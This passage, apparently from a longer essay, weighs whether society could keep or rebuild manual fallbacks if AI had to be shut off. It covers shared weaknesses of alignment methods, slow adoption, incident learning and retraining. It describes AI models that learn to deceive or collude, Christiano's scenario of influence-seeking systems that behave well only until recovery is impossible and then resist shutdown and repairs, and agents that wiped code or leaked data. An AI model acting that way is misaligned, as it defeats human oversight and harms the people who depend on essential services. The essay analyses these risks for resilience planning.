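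The main reply is that the substitutes may share the fault. Dung and Mai (2025) examined a closely related problem in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Many researchers hope to make AI safe with several layers of protection, in case one fails. If ten protections each have a 10% chance of failing and fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%.

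Dung and Mai compared seven ways of aligning AI with seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the methods fit easily into developers' existing training methods. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and training makes the model produce more of the kinds they prefer. In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), another AI system does some or all of the judging, guided by written principles. In *weak-to-strong* training, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. The table compares these three with *representation engineering*, which adjusts patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty.

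| Could this condition defeat the method? | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept extra cost or lower performance | No | No | No | No |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models learn early in training to deceive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
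| Judging work isn't much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over safely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three convenient methods share five weaknesses. If models from two developers both rely on these methods, a serious failure in one model is a reason to worry about the other, even if the companies have never shared code.

The risk depends on how often faults in different models have a shared cause. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of a dangerous fault. If faults are independent, finding one in the first model leaves the chance for its rival at 10%. If half of the first model's risk comes from a cause that would affect every model, finding a fault in it raises the chance for the rival to about 53%. Adding more rivals doesn't help much, because there is a 50% chance that the fault came from the shared cause, in which case every rival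 is faulty too.

Dung and Mai's work shows why the number of suppliers is a poor measure of how many independent substitutes society has, but it doesn't show that current models would fail together. They call their analysis highly exploratory, and it concerns training methods rather than the replacement of one working system by another. Even two models with the same weakness may fail years apart.

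Dung and Mai's results also suggest a better kind of substitute, and they propose keeping different alignment methods in reserve in case conditions change. One candidate is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. In theory it avoids several of the shared weaknesses, but Dung and Mai expect it to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies have a strong incentive not to build it. Substitution therefore depends on somebody maintaining an AI system different enough to escape the fault, and on people being able to establish that it is different enough before they have to rely on it.

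### Slow adoption and resilient institutions

Society may also have decades to prepare. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case for this view. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and argue that although a laboratory can quickly build a better model, its effect on the economy depends on how fast people and organizations change the way they work. They expect these changes to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. They want governments to concentrate on *resilience*, the ability to withstand and recover from harm.

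On this view, a hospital would have years to learn what its AI does badly before relying on it for anything vital. It could keep its paper charts until it trusted the replacement, and regulators could write rules as problems appeared. The 2026 surveys fit this view fairly well, since most firms with AI used it lightly and had kept their staff.

Slow adoption of AI doesn't by itself preserve a manual fallback. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors, and most eventually got rid of their steam engines and drive shafts. If a distributor's manual capacity falls by two percentage points a year, it drops from 100% to 20% in 40 years, and the fallback is then as weak as if the drop had taken four. The extra time helps only if somebody uses it to maintain the fallback, and the loss is easy to miss while the AI system is working.

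Institutions would be more likely to do this if they benefited from it. Jackson argues that they could, because countries and companies compete on the benefits of AI minus the harm from its accidents. He borrows the idea of *normal accidents* from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" in a different sense. Both senses could apply to AI, which could spread as slowly as electricity and still have accidents that nobody can entirely prevent.

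Suppose a company gains 100 a year from AI and loses 95 to accidents, so it keeps 5. A better-prepared rival adopts AI five years later and loses 5% less to accidents, so it keeps 9.75. The rival's cumulative net gain overtakes the first company's a little over ten years after the first company adopted AI. Jackson gives a similar illustration without specific amounts. His illustration leaves out the cost of preparation, although he accepts elsewhere that fallbacks cost money to maintain. If preparation costs the rival 5 a year, it keeps only 4.75 and never catches up.

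Preparation pays for itself when accidents are common and expensive, but may not when they are rare. This is a problem for the hard case, because a company can lose money on its fallback every year until the year society abandons AI. Jackson also describes a "weakest-link" problem, which researchers noticed after the attacks of September 2001, in which a firm may not protect itself if it expects to suffer anyway from the failures of less careful firms.

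The evidence that institutions are preparing is mixed. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which almost a quarter used AI agents at least moderately but only one in five had a mature system for governing them. He also finds that the American and Chinese AI strategies discuss risks without treating the ability to manage them as a national advantage. He recommends that infrastructure operators keep the ability to run without AI, even if this is less efficient, and warns that failures will be extremely hard to deal with if a system can't function at all without AI.

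Resilience can also mean keeping the AI running. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States aim to avoid disaster whatever course artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work) takes, rather than race to build it or try to slow it down. Their strategy includes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, partly to deter conflict and protect technological progress.

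This could reduce the damage from an attack by a rival country. But it wouldn't by itself give anyone a way to manage without AI, and some measures that help AI services survive an attack, such as keeping extra copies in more places, could make them harder to stop. The disagreement about slow adoption is therefore partly about how institutions will use the time it gives them. Measuring manual capacity in essential services every few years as AI use grows would do more to settle this than a falling AI adoption rate.

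### Learning from small incidents

Small failures could teach people to keep fallbacks before a large one happens. Jackson lists incidents in which AI agents wiped companies' code and leaked sensitive information. He points out that such incidents can be a good sign, because people learn to use a new technology by making mistakes with it. Organizations that adopt AI later can learn from early adopters' mistakes without suffering the same damage.

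The attack on Hugging Face suggests that people do respond to warnings, but the proposed laws and pauses in training that followed did little to help anyone work without AI.

Christiano anticipated the argument. He replied that reducing dependence may be so expensive that society doesn't act until it gets a clear warning. If people become good at catching small failures early, they may never experience a medium-sized one, and the first failure large enough to persuade them to act might also be too large to recover from.

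Catching small failures is still worthwhile because it makes large ones rarer. Suppose 1,000 small failures happen each year and people contain 99% of them. Ten grow to medium size, and people contain 99% of those too, so a large failure happens about once in ten years. If people instead contain 99.99% of the small failures and still contain 99% of the medium ones, a medium failure happens about once in ten years and a large one about once in a thousand.

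Now suppose people had become good at containing medium failures by practising on ten a year, and that without this practice they contain only half of them. A large failure then happens about once in 20 years, which is still better than once in ten but far worse than once in a thousand. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how success with small failures could make people overconfident about large ones.

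Small failures may also mislead users, who can wait out an AI outage of a few hours and conclude that they don't need a fallback. An outage, like a test, clearly reveals a missing fallback only if it lasts longer than the stocks.

Christiano feared that some systems would behave well only while people could still recover. If so, small failures would also be a poor guide to the large one, because they would mostly come from clumsy systems that misbehaved too early. This part of the argument assumes that systems can judge when recovery has become impossible, and neither Christiano nor his critics offered direct evidence that they can.

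Learning from incidents is a weaker defence if people practise only on failures that end before anyone needs the manual fallback. Deliberate tests avoid much of this problem, because people can make a test last a week without waiting for an accident. With such tests, learning from incidents could work quite well for ordinary breakdowns.

### Relearning and rebuilding

Even if switching off AI caused serious disruption, people might rebuild. Society ran without today's AI systems only a few years ago, and many of the people who ran it are still alive. Farms, roads and power stations would still exist after a shutdown, and if AI had replaced many workers, there would be plenty of people to hire. On this view, losing AI would be painful but temporary, like the damage from a war.

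The calculations on retraining support part of this argument. A function with enough experienced staff left to teach newcomers could return to full staffing in about six months, although its staff would be less skilled than before. In the long run, a society with books, schools and some experienced teachers could probably relearn almost any job that people once did by hand.

A recovery in six months would not help people who run out of food after two weeks. It is also an open question whether older methods could feed today's population at all. The whole economy would need people to teach those methods at the same time. A distributor could retrain its planners in three weeks and still deliver nothing if its haulage contractor needed eight. The relevant recovery time is therefore how long the slowest essential service takes to reach the minimum people need.

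An economy can sometimes work around a slow service. The army might lend trucks, and shops might sell a few basic foods instead of thousands of products. This simpler economy would need much less planning, so estimates based on restoring normal output are probably too pessimistic. Governments could study in advance how much simpler the economy could get before people were in danger.

Christiano gave another reason why society might not recover. After an ordinary disaster, nothing is trying to prevent repairs. In his scenario, the immediate damage might look much like any other breakdown of a complicated system, but powerful influence-seeking AI systems would still be running afterwards, and people probably couldn't get rid of them. Enough teachers and time would not be sufficient if those systems controlled the electricity supply or could interfere with repairs.

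This reply is strong only if people have failed to stop the AI. Two people could agree on every figure about stocks and retraining but disagree about whether society would recover, because one expects a complete shutdown and the other expects systems to keep running.

A country that had stopped its AI might also be reluctant to finish rebuilding without it. Christiano expected states that restrained AI to fall behind others quickly, both economically and militarily. If he is right, pressure to switch the systems back on would begin well before the new dispatchers had finished training.
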